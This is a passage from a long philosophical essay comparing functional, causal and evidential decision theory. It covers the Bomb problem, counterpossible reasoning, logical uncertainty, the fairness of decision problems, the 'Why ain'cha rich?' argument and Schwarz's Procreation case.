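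| What she sees | How often a functional agent sees it | What her choice costs her then |
|---|---|---|
| A full second box | 99% | $1,000 |
| The city, after her rescue | 99% | $1,000 |
| The blackmail letter, with an error rate of 0.09% | 0.09% | $999,000 |
| The bomb | Once in a trillion trillion | Her life, less $100 |

The hitchhiker is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, so she has already benefited from the disposition that makes her pay. The woman who takes Left burns without having benefited from hers. It would have saved her $100 if the predictor had been right, but the predictor was wrong. This difference may be why many people would pay the driver and still refuse to touch the bomb. FDT gives it no weight because a functional agent averages over everything she might have seen, and Guaranteed Payoffs gives it no weight either.

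### Judging the choice after the error

Defenders of FDT object that *Bomb* starts after an almost impossible event and then judges the agent by it. In the comments under MacAskill's critique, Demski compares her to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and loses. The loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it and judge them by how well they do across that whole process. By this standard Left is the better choice, because an agent who would take Left nearly always finds the box empty and keeps her $100.

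The comparison fails in an important respect, because a gambler who learns that he has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent who sees the bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost a bet that nobody can make him pay. He may have good reasons to pay, but it isn't obvious that the favourable odds he had when he placed the bet are one of them.

MacAskill also objects to judging a choice by the agent's earlier credences. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Her earlier credences favour avocado, but it would be silly to order it. Demski replies, convincingly, that the agent uses her earlier credences to score plans, and "order whichever I turn out to like" scores better than "order avocado whatever I learn". A plan that uses the evidence wins whenever the evidence doesn't depend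 on the plan. Following the best plan therefore differs from acting on what she sees only in cases like *Bomb*, where what she sees depends on how she would respond to it.

Demski describes the remaining disagreement using a game tree, which shows the possible events starting before the forecast. The functional agent wants the strategy with the best average result from the root of the tree. The causal agent wants a strategy that is also best from every branch she might reach, however unlikely. In most problems one strategy meets both standards, so ordinary experience gives little guidance about which standard to give up when they conflict.

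The story also leaves out what the simulation saw. One commenter under MacAskill's critique points out that if the predictor showed the simulation an empty Left box, it did not predict how the agent responds to a bomb. An agent who doesn't update can then take Left when it is empty and Right when she sees a bomb. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, like the participant in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. If she cares only about herself, she should decide as though she were real and take Right, because a simulation that stops existing once it has chosen gains nothing from Left. The commenter notes that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without singling out one inhabitant as "me". This is a real limitation for human beings, who plausibly do care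 about themselves in this way.

Another commenter thinks that someone who faces the bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor. This matters even to an agent who doesn't update, if she had some doubt to begin with. If avoiding the fire is worth $10 billion to her, Left scores higher only if her initial credence in meeting a bomb despite being someone who would take Left is below one in a hundred million. That credence has to cover lies, pranks and broken equipment as well as honest errors. Hardly anyone could be so confident in a stranger's note, so a functional agent in anything like real life would pay the $100. *Bomb* tests what FDT implies under an extreme assumption, but the test is still fair because Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as the correct account of rational choice.

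They expect readers to find some of their conclusions odd, and they consider the charge that a functional agent is deluded about what she can control. They reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world has the same problem, since she imagines taking other acts when only one is physically possible. They think any principled objection to imagining a different output for a function applies equally to imagining a different act. The reply works for a perfect predictor, when both agents have to imagine something that can't happen. It works less well for *Bomb*, where an agent who takes Left will burn, but the functional agent's hypothetical gives that result almost no weight.

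### Advice about choices or about commitments

Much of the dispute concerns what a decision theory is for. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, says much of the criticism centres on MacAskill's charge that FDT makes implausible recommendations. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid grants that people who one-box are better off on average, but holds that a decision theory should describe which choices are rational, not what kind of agent to be. A commenter there suggests dropping the word "rational" and asking what each theory achieves. He would prefer FDT if it makes him better off on average and CDT only lets him call himself rational. That attitude is sensible for someone choosing a theory in advance, but it doesn't help the woman in front of the bomb, who can no longer expect the average outcome.

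Some who are sympathetic to FDT have proposed a compromise in which the theory is no longer a rival to CDT and EDT. On this proposal, an agent makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had foreseen her situation. CDT or EDT may still describe which act is rational at the moment of choice. The functional agent then refuses to pay a blackmailer because she is keeping her earlier commitment. Ordinary people do something similar when they get up early because they resolved to the night before, although they would now rather sleep.

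This recasting leaves the theory's advice unchanged but makes it easier to understand. It also avoids the claim that burning to death to save $100 is the rational act. The agent takes Left because she is committed to it, much as a person might die to keep a promise. But a promise is usually made to someone else. In *Bomb*, the predictor is dead and nobody else exists, so the agent could let down only her past self.

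The proposal also depends on the agent having made the commitment. A commenter under MacAskill's critique argues that a selfish agent who had not yet opened her eyes would want to bind herself to take Left. Another replies that if she didn't bind herself, it is rational for her to take Right, and admits to having no answer to this. The first then agrees. An agent who has never heard of the general commitment is likewise not bound by it when the blackmailer's letter arrives, whereas under FDT she should refuse regardless of what she resolved beforehand.

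Timing is a further problem for a causal agent. If the predictor in *Bomb* died before she was born, no commitment of hers could have caused the forecast. Binding herself to take Left would gain her nothing if a bomb was there, so she has no causal reason to make that commitment at any point in her life. An evidential agent who hasn't yet looked does have a reason, because her commitment would be evidence that Left is empty. A functional agent also has one, because the forecast depends on what her decision function returns. The advice "Do what you would have committed to do" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which theory the agent uses to choose her commitments and when she chooses them.

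## Can an agent reason about her function giving an output it does not give?

A functional agent evaluates each act by supposing that her decision function returns it. For every act except the one the function actually returns, this supposition is a counterpossible, meaning that it could not be true. Unless these suppositions have definite content, the scores for the acts she rejects are meaningless, and she has no grounds for rejecting those acts.

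Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal agents also imagine acts they cannot perform, at least in a deterministic world. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, denies that the cases are alike. When a causal agent considers taking one box, he says, she imagines that her decision function returned "one box". That phrase can mean whichever function she happens to run, and she could have run a different one. Her scenario may conflict with the past or the laws of nature, but those could also have been different, unlike the sum of two numbers.

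### What follows from a false sum

Schwarz's most basic objection starts from how mathematicians reason from false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. A functional agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if her function returned "both boxes", the second box would be empty, would hold a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, would contain a round square.

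Write 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both boxes", and suppose she can prove that her function returns 1. If she now supposes that it returns 2, then 1 = 2, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 979,000 and adding 11,000 gives 11,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing then scores as much as one-boxing, and she can use the same method to give it any other score, so she can't use these scores to compare the two options.

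Philosophers disagree about whether impossible suppositions have to work this way. On David Lewis's theory of "what if" statements, every counterpossible is true, so none of them can guide a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares cite others, including Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who deny that all counterpossibles are trivial. Ordinary judgement supports this view. It seems true that if 6288 + 1048 made 7337, two working calculators would both show 7337, and false that they would show different numbers. A functional agent needs a rule that determines which consequences she may draw from her supposition.

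### Credences that break the laws of probability

Suppose she has such a rule. Schwarz doubts that her revised credences would still obey the laws of probability. She presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because an agent who is no longer sure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that her function does not return the output she is supposing. She therefore gives the axioms a probability of 1 and one of their consequences a probability of 0. This violates the laws of probability, because a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever entails it.

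This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a *representation theorem* James Joyce published in 1999 supports FDT. Such a theorem states conditions on an agent's preferences and shows that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Joyce's version covers both causal and evidential decision theory, because it leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT merely specifies this in another way, so the theorem applies to it too.

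Schwarz argues that FDT fails two of the theorem's opening conditions. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, her credences stay coherent and she performs the act in the supposed scenario. An agent who follows FDT fails the second condition when she considers refusing a blackmailer, because she supposes that she probably gets no letter and so probably doesn't refuse.

The mismatch between acts and outputs looks repairable. If the theorem ranked outputs instead of acts, supposing an output would make that output certain, and Schwarz himself advises Yudkowsky and Soares to restate their theory in terms of outputs. The loss of coherence is more serious. Functional theorists can say that hypotheticals aren't beliefs, so an agent won't bet on them and can't lose money through their incoherence, but that doesn't supply the missing theorem. Even the agent's ordinary credences break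 the classical laws of probability, because Yudkowsky and Soares let her put slightly less than all of her credence on 7336 as the value of 6288 + 1048, and the rest on false sums. Until someone proves a theorem for credences of this kind, FDT will lack the derivation from conditions on preference that its two rivals have.

### What would the function return elsewhere?

An agent who supposes that her function returned something different here must also settle what it would return in other situations. Schwarz says that philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that an event at a particular time went differently, but a claim about a function has no place or date. Suppose her function returns "pay" today, when she can give $1,000 to the driver who rescued her from the desert, and "one box" tomorrow, when she faces Newcomb's problem. If imagining that it returned "keep the money" leads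 her to imagine that it would also return "both boxes", she will count losing tomorrow's million as a cost of keeping the $1,000, and her reason for paying the driver will come from Newcomb's problem.

In the simple version of the formula, each input has its own variable, and the agent changes one output while holding the others fixed. But one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples requires the outputs to change together. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a day at the gym at $1,000, and she must go a few dozen times to get fit. They argue that a functional agent goes today because, if today is not relevantly different from later days, she should assume that she will make the same choice on those days as she does now.

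But her observations differ from day to day, if only in the date, so her function never receives the same input twice. If she held its later outputs fixed, going today would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, unless today's visit was the decisive one. So the example works only if something in her graph links the outputs, and she has to know which differences between inputs are relevant. The date clearly isn't relevant, but it is harder to say whether the difference between a driver and a pair of boxes is.

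### A world with different arithmetic

Philosophers often evaluate a "what if" by considering the most similar world in which the supposition is true. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill applies this method to the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In such a world, he argues, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world with no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value.

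If he is right, a functional agent whose life is worth living would find that every output except her actual one leads to a lifeless universe. She would therefore approve of whatever her function already returns, including "take the $1". MacAskill concludes that, without an account of its hypotheticals, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

Yudkowsky and Soares treat hypotheticals as notes on scratch paper, so an agent can change the output of her function and leave physics as it is. They do not say that she should look for the nearest world. This answers the point about atoms, but it raises the question of what makes one hypothetical better than another. In the hypothetical for two-boxing, the right conclusion has to be that the box is probably empty, not that it is probably full. She can't settle this directly from experience, because her function returns only one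 output on that input and she never sees the results of any other.

### Mathematicians and unproved claims

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians already reason about claims that may be impossible. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. Nobody had proved or refuted it when they wrote. Either the conjecture or its denial is presumably contradictory, yet mathematicians can discuss what would follow from each. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a functional agent does not need a theory of every impossible supposition. She only needs to know things like how a particular forecast would change if her function returned something else, and people can often work this out when they notice that someone is predicting them.

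The comparison works for an agent who is still deliberating. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says that another output may seem *conceptually* possible to her before she chooses, although it is logically impossible. But mathematicians can take both sides of the conjecture seriously only because they don't know which is true. If someone proved it, supposing it false would lead to a contradiction. A functional agent in Newcomb's problem soon becomes almost certain that she will take one box, but Yudkowsky and Soares want her to keep evaluating two-boxing as she did before.

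The mathematician and the functional agent also ask different questions. The mathematician asks what else is true if the conjecture is in fact false, which is a question about evidence. The functional agent asks what would be different if her function returned something else. Someone may be able to answer the first question but not the second, just as someone can know how strongly smoking is correlated with cancer without knowing what would happen if people quit.

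### Arrows, proofs and probabilities

The published formula for FDT avoids contradictions because no arrow runs from D, the output of the agent's function, to the rules of addition, so changing D leaves those rules unchanged. Her credences within the graph are coherent because the graph leaves out the arithmetic that determines D's real value. But this means that the formula's result depends on which arrows the graph includes. Someone who omitted the arrow from D to the prediction would get two-boxing from the same formula.

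Soares and Fallenstein had tried a graph of this kind in 2015, and reported that they did not know how to represent logical relations in it or how a change in one place should spread to others. The direction of the arrows is especially hard to determine. An experimenter can learn that a switch controls a lamp, and not the reverse, by moving the switch and then, separately, unscrewing the bulb. But if two programs must return the same output, each output follows from the other, and because the outputs are mathematical facts, nobody can change one to see what happens to the other.

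Instead of relying on arrows in a dependency graph, an agent might look for proofs of what each output would earn her. If she faces an exact copy of herself, she can discover the connection between their outputs by reading the two programs. However, this method can run into the five-and-ten problem. It also helps less with a predictor who is right 99% of the time or a twin who reasons only roughly as she does, because exact proofs about them are harder to find.

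In such cases she needs probabilities for mathematical claims that she can't yet settle. Theorists call uncertainty about such claims *logical uncertainty*, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite work on it going back to a 1983 paper by the philosopher Daniel Garber. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves these probabilities as it proves more. With such probabilities, an agent could be reasonably unsure of her own output, and could estimate how likely a predictor's program is to return the same one. But she could use them only to work out what to expect on *learning* that her function returns "both boxes". To use them in FDT, she must either find a way to infer from this what would be different if her function did return "both boxes", or accept that what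 she would expect on learning it is enough.

### Supposing that she is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, because some possible agents choose A, even if they don't follow FDT. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that a functional agent is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed in every hypothetical, but they don't explain why.

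His suggestion resembles FDT′, the variant in which an agent imagines running a different function, but it need not keep the forecast fixed as FDT′ did. If she had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that kind of agent and made a different forecast. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, and she doesn't have to suppose anything false about arithmetic to get these values.

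MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how to draw this. They give each variable in a causal graph a *mechanism*, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind an agent's act is her *decision rule*, and the forecast depends on that rule. To evaluate a rule r, she works out her expected utility given do(rule = r), without conditioning on anything she has observed. If the graph contains only physical causes, this is *updateless CDT*. If the graph also contains logical connections, they define FDT by the same formula. *Updateless EDT* conditions on the rule instead of setting it. The table lists the choices they derive.

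| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT matches FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem, so an agent can one-box in them without supposing anything impossible. The two theories disagree about whether she should cooperate with her twin, who in this version has identical source code. Updateless CDT has her suppose that her own copy of the code had produced a different rule. Her twin's copy stays the same, so she does better by defecting. Only FDT has her suppose something about a logical fact, namely that the code produces a different rule wherever it runs. Her twin then changes too, so she cooperates.

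An agent also needs the logical version when someone has predicted her from an earlier state that she can no longer affect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who obtains the original source code of an AI system that trades stocks. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. Causal reasoning gives it no reason to do so, because nothing it does now can change what the researcher learns from the old code. Soares and Fallenstein say that even an updateless version of CDT pays. A system that considers what would follow if its reasoning had come out differently expects the researcher to have foreseen the rewrite. It therefore rewrites itself,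 and the researcher never releases the virus.

MacDermott and colleagues can describe an experiment that would supply the numbers an agent needs to apply a causal theory. An experimenter would randomly assign acts or decision rules to similar agents and record how they fare. But no one can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal what would happen if some code produced a different rule everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". Their graphs show which cases require a logical supposition, but not how an agent could find out what follows from one.

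Sjölander's structural equations have a similar limit. He represents an agent as one complete set of values for the background factors in a causal model, and adds a variable for the decision theory she follows. In his model of Newcomb's problem, that variable can affect the prediction, because the theory she follows might show in her eye movements or brain activity. Supposing that she followed a different theory is then an ordinary causal supposition. But Sjölander does not define FDT, and his agents act independently of one another, so his framework does not cover twins.

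His treatment of counterfactuals does make the functional agent's task clearer. To set a variable to some value, he deletes the equation that determines it and inserts the value wherever the variable appears in other equations. If the agent deletes the equation for D, she removes the fact that made her supposition impossible, and no contradiction arises unless the same fact appears elsewhere under another name. If the predictor's program computes the same function, the fact does appear elsewhere, and she must also change the equation for that program. So she has to find every part of her model that repeats the fact, which requires a theory of subjunctive dependence, and nobody has one.

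### Conditioning on the function's output

In the evidential version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote, the agent conditions on her function's output instead of intervening on it. She scores each act by

Σₛ P(s | D = a) · u(a, s)

This theory doesn't require a graph. It looks like EDT with "I do a" replaced by "my function returns a", and the replacement often makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues observe that evidence about what an agent decides here and now is also evidence about what agents like her decide in situations like hers, and vice versa.

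A more important change is that the footnote's formula does not condition on what the agent has observed. She therefore refuses to pay the termite blackmailer and leaves the $1,000 beside a full transparent box. Updateless EDT recommends the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. It also avoids the epistemic problem, because it uses only correlations.

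How the agent identifies her function determines whether anything else separates evidential FDT from updateless EDT. The twins' choices match 60% of the time only because of their upbringing. If D stands for "whatever function I happen to run", learning that it returns "cooperate" is evidence that her parents taught both children to be generous, so she cooperates. If D names a particular function that she knows she runs, its output is a mathematical fact that is not evidence about her parents, and she defects, as FDT recommends. The footnote identifies the function by its exact inputs, so D seems to name a particular function there, but an agent who cannot inspect herself may not know which function that is.

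Even when D names a particular function, the function's output can be evidence about mathematical facts that don't depend on it. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going left costs her $1,000. She holds a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if a distant digit of π, which she doesn't know, is even. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an obscure step in her function makes it return "left" if that digit is even and "right" if it is odd. If there is no such step, she considers the two outputs equally likely whatever the digit is. The probability that the digit is even is 0.505 given that her function returns "left", and 0.495 given that it returns "right". That difference adds $10,000 to the ticket's expected value, which is more than the $1,000 cost of going left, so she goes left if she conditions on the output.

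An agent who intervenes on D goes right, because no digit of π depends on what her function returns. The case has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, with a mathematical fact in place of the lesion. Levinstein and Soares argued that no physical condition can have an arrow into D, but another mathematical fact can. Anyone who thinks going left is a mistake needs more than conditional credences about functions, however good they are.

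### Certainty about the output

Conditioning on the output also brings back the evidential agent's problem with zero probabilities, in a worse form. She can give some probability to an act she won't choose because her hand might slip, but a mathematical function has no such chance of error. The coherence that Joyce's theorem requires would make her certain of D's value, so evidential FDT would have only one act to evaluate.

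Schwarz points out that many theorists, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, deny that an act with probability zero must have an undefined expected utility. Treating conditional probabilities as basic helps if the act is possible, but a false statement about D is a contradiction. The usual rules for basic conditional probabilities either exclude contradictory conditions or give every statement a probability of 1 under them. Under the second kind of rule, the agent would be certain both that the box was full and that it was empty.

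If she keeps a little doubt about D, she can condition on the other outputs, but her inferences may have little to do with her options, as in the cosmic ray problem. Suppose she has checked a proof that her function returns "one box". If she conditions on it returning "both boxes", the most likely explanation is that she made a mistake in checking the proof, so she should also doubt whatever else she worked out in the same way.

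She could condition earlier, while she is still unsure what her function returns. But then her choice may depend on how far she has got in working out her output, whereas the choice of an agent who intervenes on D in a fixed graph does not.

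## Which theory does better, and by what measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares had no general account of how an agent should suppose that her decision function returns a different output, so they defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. They say an agent who follows it gets more of what she wants than one who follows causal or evidential decision theory. They call this the *argument from utility*, and they think their arguments about commitments and blindfolds are persuasive because of it.

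The claim covers only problems they call *fair*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. FDT seems to them superior in all of these. Since EDT does just as well in Newcomb's problem, they must mean that FDT never does worse and sometimes does better, as the draft that Schwarz refereed put it. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they offer no proof that none exists.

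### Problems that count as fair

The claim needs some restriction because anyone can design a game that rewards bad reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine agents who always choose the act that comes first alphabetically. These agents would do badly almost everywhere, but they would get rich if a predictor paid only them. A mind reader could likewise give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds to the act it expects, whatever the reasoning behind it, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

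One of Yudkowsky and Soares's footnotes describes a harder case. Someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anybody who takes the same act as the copy. The punishment depends only on the act, so the game seems to meet the definition of fairness. Yet a functional agent always loses, while causal and evidential agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game intuitively unfair to the functional agent, and would compare her result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of a causal agent. But they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists, so they cannot yet define the class of problems their main claim is about.

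Schwarz adds that the definition favours different theories under different readings of "depends". If the word means that the agent's act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best in fair problems. If it refers to what would happen if she acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she cannot control. FDT does best only if the word means something close to subjunctive dependence.

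In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski suggests using single-player game trees, which he also uses to analyse *Bomb*. This setting needs no definition of fairness, because a tree can't record which theory the player uses and so can't represent an unfair problem. The best policy is the one that does best on average from the root, as updateless decision theory recommends. The claim that updateless decision theory does best is therefore exact, but true almost by definition. The setting also leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about mathematical facts, where FDT was supposed to contribute something new.

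### Four ways to keep score

MacAskill finds half a dozen versions of the argument from utility in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In some, FDT agents get more utility over their lives. In others, they get more on average in a repeated problem, or more "in expectation", with no mention of when the agent forms the expectation. The choice of measure often decides which theory wins. The table compares EDT and FDT on two earlier cases: the transparent boxes when the agent sees that the second box is full, and the termite letter with an infallible predictor.

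| Measure | Transparent boxes (EDT takes both / FDT takes one) | Termite letter (EDT pays / FDT refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| What the act causes, given what she knows | $1,001,000 / $1,000,000 | Refusing is $1,000 better |
| Average among people who saw the same thing and acted the same way | $1,001,000 / $1,000,000 | −$1,000 / −$1,000,000 |
| Expected utility before she sees anything | $11,000 / $990,010 | −$10,990 / −$10,000 |
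| Expected utility of an agent built before the forecast, who faces the case once | $11,000 / $990,010 | −$10,990 / −$10,000 |

An evidential agent would object to the first row, because she takes the value of an act given what she knows to be its conditional expectation, shown in the second row. So even the simplest measure, how good the act is for someone in her position, means different things to different theorists. MacAskill makes the same complaint about "expected utility" in general, since each theory's followers maximise it as they understand it.

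The last two rows agree only because the designer acts before the predictor does. If the predictor has already filled the box, designing an agent to leave the $1,000 behind only causes her to lose $1,000. Over a whole life, how well a theory does also depends on which problems the agent meets. An agent who often meets reliable predictors will gain from following FDT, but one whose neighbours persecute functional decision theorists will not.

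A commenter under MacAskill's critique gives a simple example in which the first and third measures favor different choices. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, the predictor pays her $2, but only if it forecast that she would have paid $1 after losing. Suppose she loses, and her choice now won't affect the rest of her life. Backing out saves her $1. Before the toss, though, someone who would pay after losing expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while someone who would back out expects to gain nothing. An evidential agent who knows that she has lost backs out, and a functional agent pays.

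Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional agents often do better than purely selfish causal agents on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. Functional theorists can't prove that theirs is either, and comparing results can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about which results to count.

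### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists used an argument from success against causal theorists before FDT had its name. Everyone can foresee that one-boxers will leave richer on average, so causal decision theory commits its followers to an option they know in advance does worse. Evidentialists therefore ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, call this the best-known argument for EDT.

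They were answering Frank Arntzenius, who had proposed a baseball betting case in which evidential agents predictably do *worse*. Suppose a team wins 90% of its games. A bet on the team wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on its opponents wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent chooses, someone who is never wrong tells her whether she will win her bet. If she is going to win, an evidential agent would rather win $2 than $1. If she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. Either way she backs the opponents, and she loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. Anyone who ignored the announcement and backed the team would gain an average of $0.70 a game.

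The announcement works like the termite letter, and she would avoid the loss by choosing a policy before hearing it. A causal agent also has trouble, because if she expects to back the favourites and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the favourites will lose and want to switch. Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent, which undermines it as an argument against EDT.

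Other critics think the argument proves too much. Schwarz says that causal agents consistently do better than evidential ones in a repeated version of the baseball case, so anyone who takes the riches of one-boxers as evidence for EDT should take this as evidence against it. In *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) claims that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

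Schwarz also argues that comparing riches is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner where people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists' better meals are no evidence for their theory. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue, in which a two-boxer objects that her opponent is comparing people who had different opportunities. In one version, she concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent *creates* in the long run, which need not match the wealth the agent ends up with.

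The theories also disagree about when two people face the same choice. For a causal theorist, two people in Newcomb's problem face the same choice only if their opaque boxes have the same contents. In that comparison, someone who takes both boxes always leaves with more than someone who takes only the opaque one. An evidentialist compares people who have the same evidence, whatever is in their boxes. A functional theorist compares people who enter the same set-up, before any of them has seen anything.

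This is awkward for the evidentialist when the boxes are transparent. Functional agents nearly always find a million and evidential agents nearly always find an empty box, so the functional theorist can ask her why she isn't rich. Her best answer is that people who see an empty box don't face the same choice as people who see a full one, but a causal theorist gives the same answer about opaque boxes. She can still insist that evidence matters and hidden contents don't, but then she is relying on her theory of choice, which the money agents win no longer supports independently.

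### Each theory has its own dominance

Causal theorists could once argue that success was a poor guide to which theory is better, since CDT does worse in Newcomb's problem and EDT does worse in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when these were the only two theories, it was natural to look for another standard, the usual one being dominance.

Which act dominates depends on how the agent constructs her hypotheticals. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, two-boxing dominates for a causal agent and one-boxing dominates for a functional agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an evidential notion, in which one act "dominates" another if its conditional expected utility is higher, so refraining dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral argument for one theory over another.

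Of the three notions, causal dominance has the advantage of needing no probabilities. The evidential notion is the same as the ranking by V. The functional notion also becomes a comparison of averages once the predictor can make mistakes, because a two-boxer mistaken for a one-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer mistaken for a two-boxer gets nothing.

Some two-boxers also reject the causal principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that it is false. They still recommend two-boxing, based on a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

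### Acts and dispositions

MacAskill thinks the argument from utility conflates two things that moral philosophers keep apart. A *criterion of rightness* specifies what makes a choice right, and a *decision procedure* is something a person can follow to choose well. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She should follow rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, whereas most of the claims about the success of functional agents concern how well a procedure serves them over their lives. He therefore concludes that FDT is not the same kind of theory as CDT and EDT.

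MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, and if people burn functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory. He adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations these theories require, so the best procedure for a person is mostly rough rules of thumb.

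A commenter objects that the daughter's decision theory doesn't affect whether she has the gene. That is correct if the parent is deciding what to teach her. But MacAskill was considering what he would be glad to *learn* about her, as were Yudkowsky and Soares when they spoke of great news. This is an odd test for Yudkowsky and Soares to use, because they reject it when an evidential agent applies it to her own acts.

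Demski answers the point about human brains by proposing to assess something narrower, the output of an algorithm on particular inputs. Someone can then ask which output is best in a given case without asking which procedure a person could carry out all day. He also thinks that separating acts from procedures only clarifies the main argument for FDT, which is that FDT endorses its own use while its rivals often don't. This counts strongly in FDT's favour for anyone who expects the best procedure to recommend the best acts, but MacAskill sees no reason to expect that.

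He calls his own proposal *global expected utility theory*, and it assesses acts, characters and rules separately. Its causal form implies that defecting against a twin can be the right act, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because she will play again or because other people can tell what she is like. Neither reason applies if the game happens only once and nobody will ever learn the result. A functional agent cooperates with her twin even then, so global causal decision theory captures only part of what FDT recommends.

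### An agent who owes her life to the theory

In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, an agent knows that having a child would make her miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not have had her, and she would rather exist miserably than not exist. A functional agent therefore has the child. Schwarz concludes that functional agents have much worse lives in this case than causal ones.

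Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and that a life without children is worth 100 to her, a life with a child 60, and never existing 0. Let s be the probability that her father's choice came from the same decision function as hers, on the same input; otherwise she would exist whatever her function returned. Functional decision theory then values having a child at 60 and not having one at 100 × (1 − s), so a functional agent has the child if s is greater than 0.4. Causal and evidential agents take their own existence as given and remain childless, which is worth 100.

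The last two measures in the table also give different results in this case. At s = 0.5, having the child scores 60 and not having the child scores 50, if the agent's own existence counts as something she has not yet observed. But a designer who built her today would not choose FDT for her, because her father made his decision long ago. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. An average would favour them only if it included people who were never born.

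One reader of Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible. If the father had a child only because *his* father followed FDT, the same must be true of the grandfather, and so on up the line. The first FDT agent in the family had no such reason, so he would have had no descendants. Schwarz answered that he never meant the dependence to be perfect, so the story contains no contradiction. That makes the case possible, but the father must still have had similar beliefs about his own father for his function to have received the same input, and someone in the family must have had a child for a different reason.

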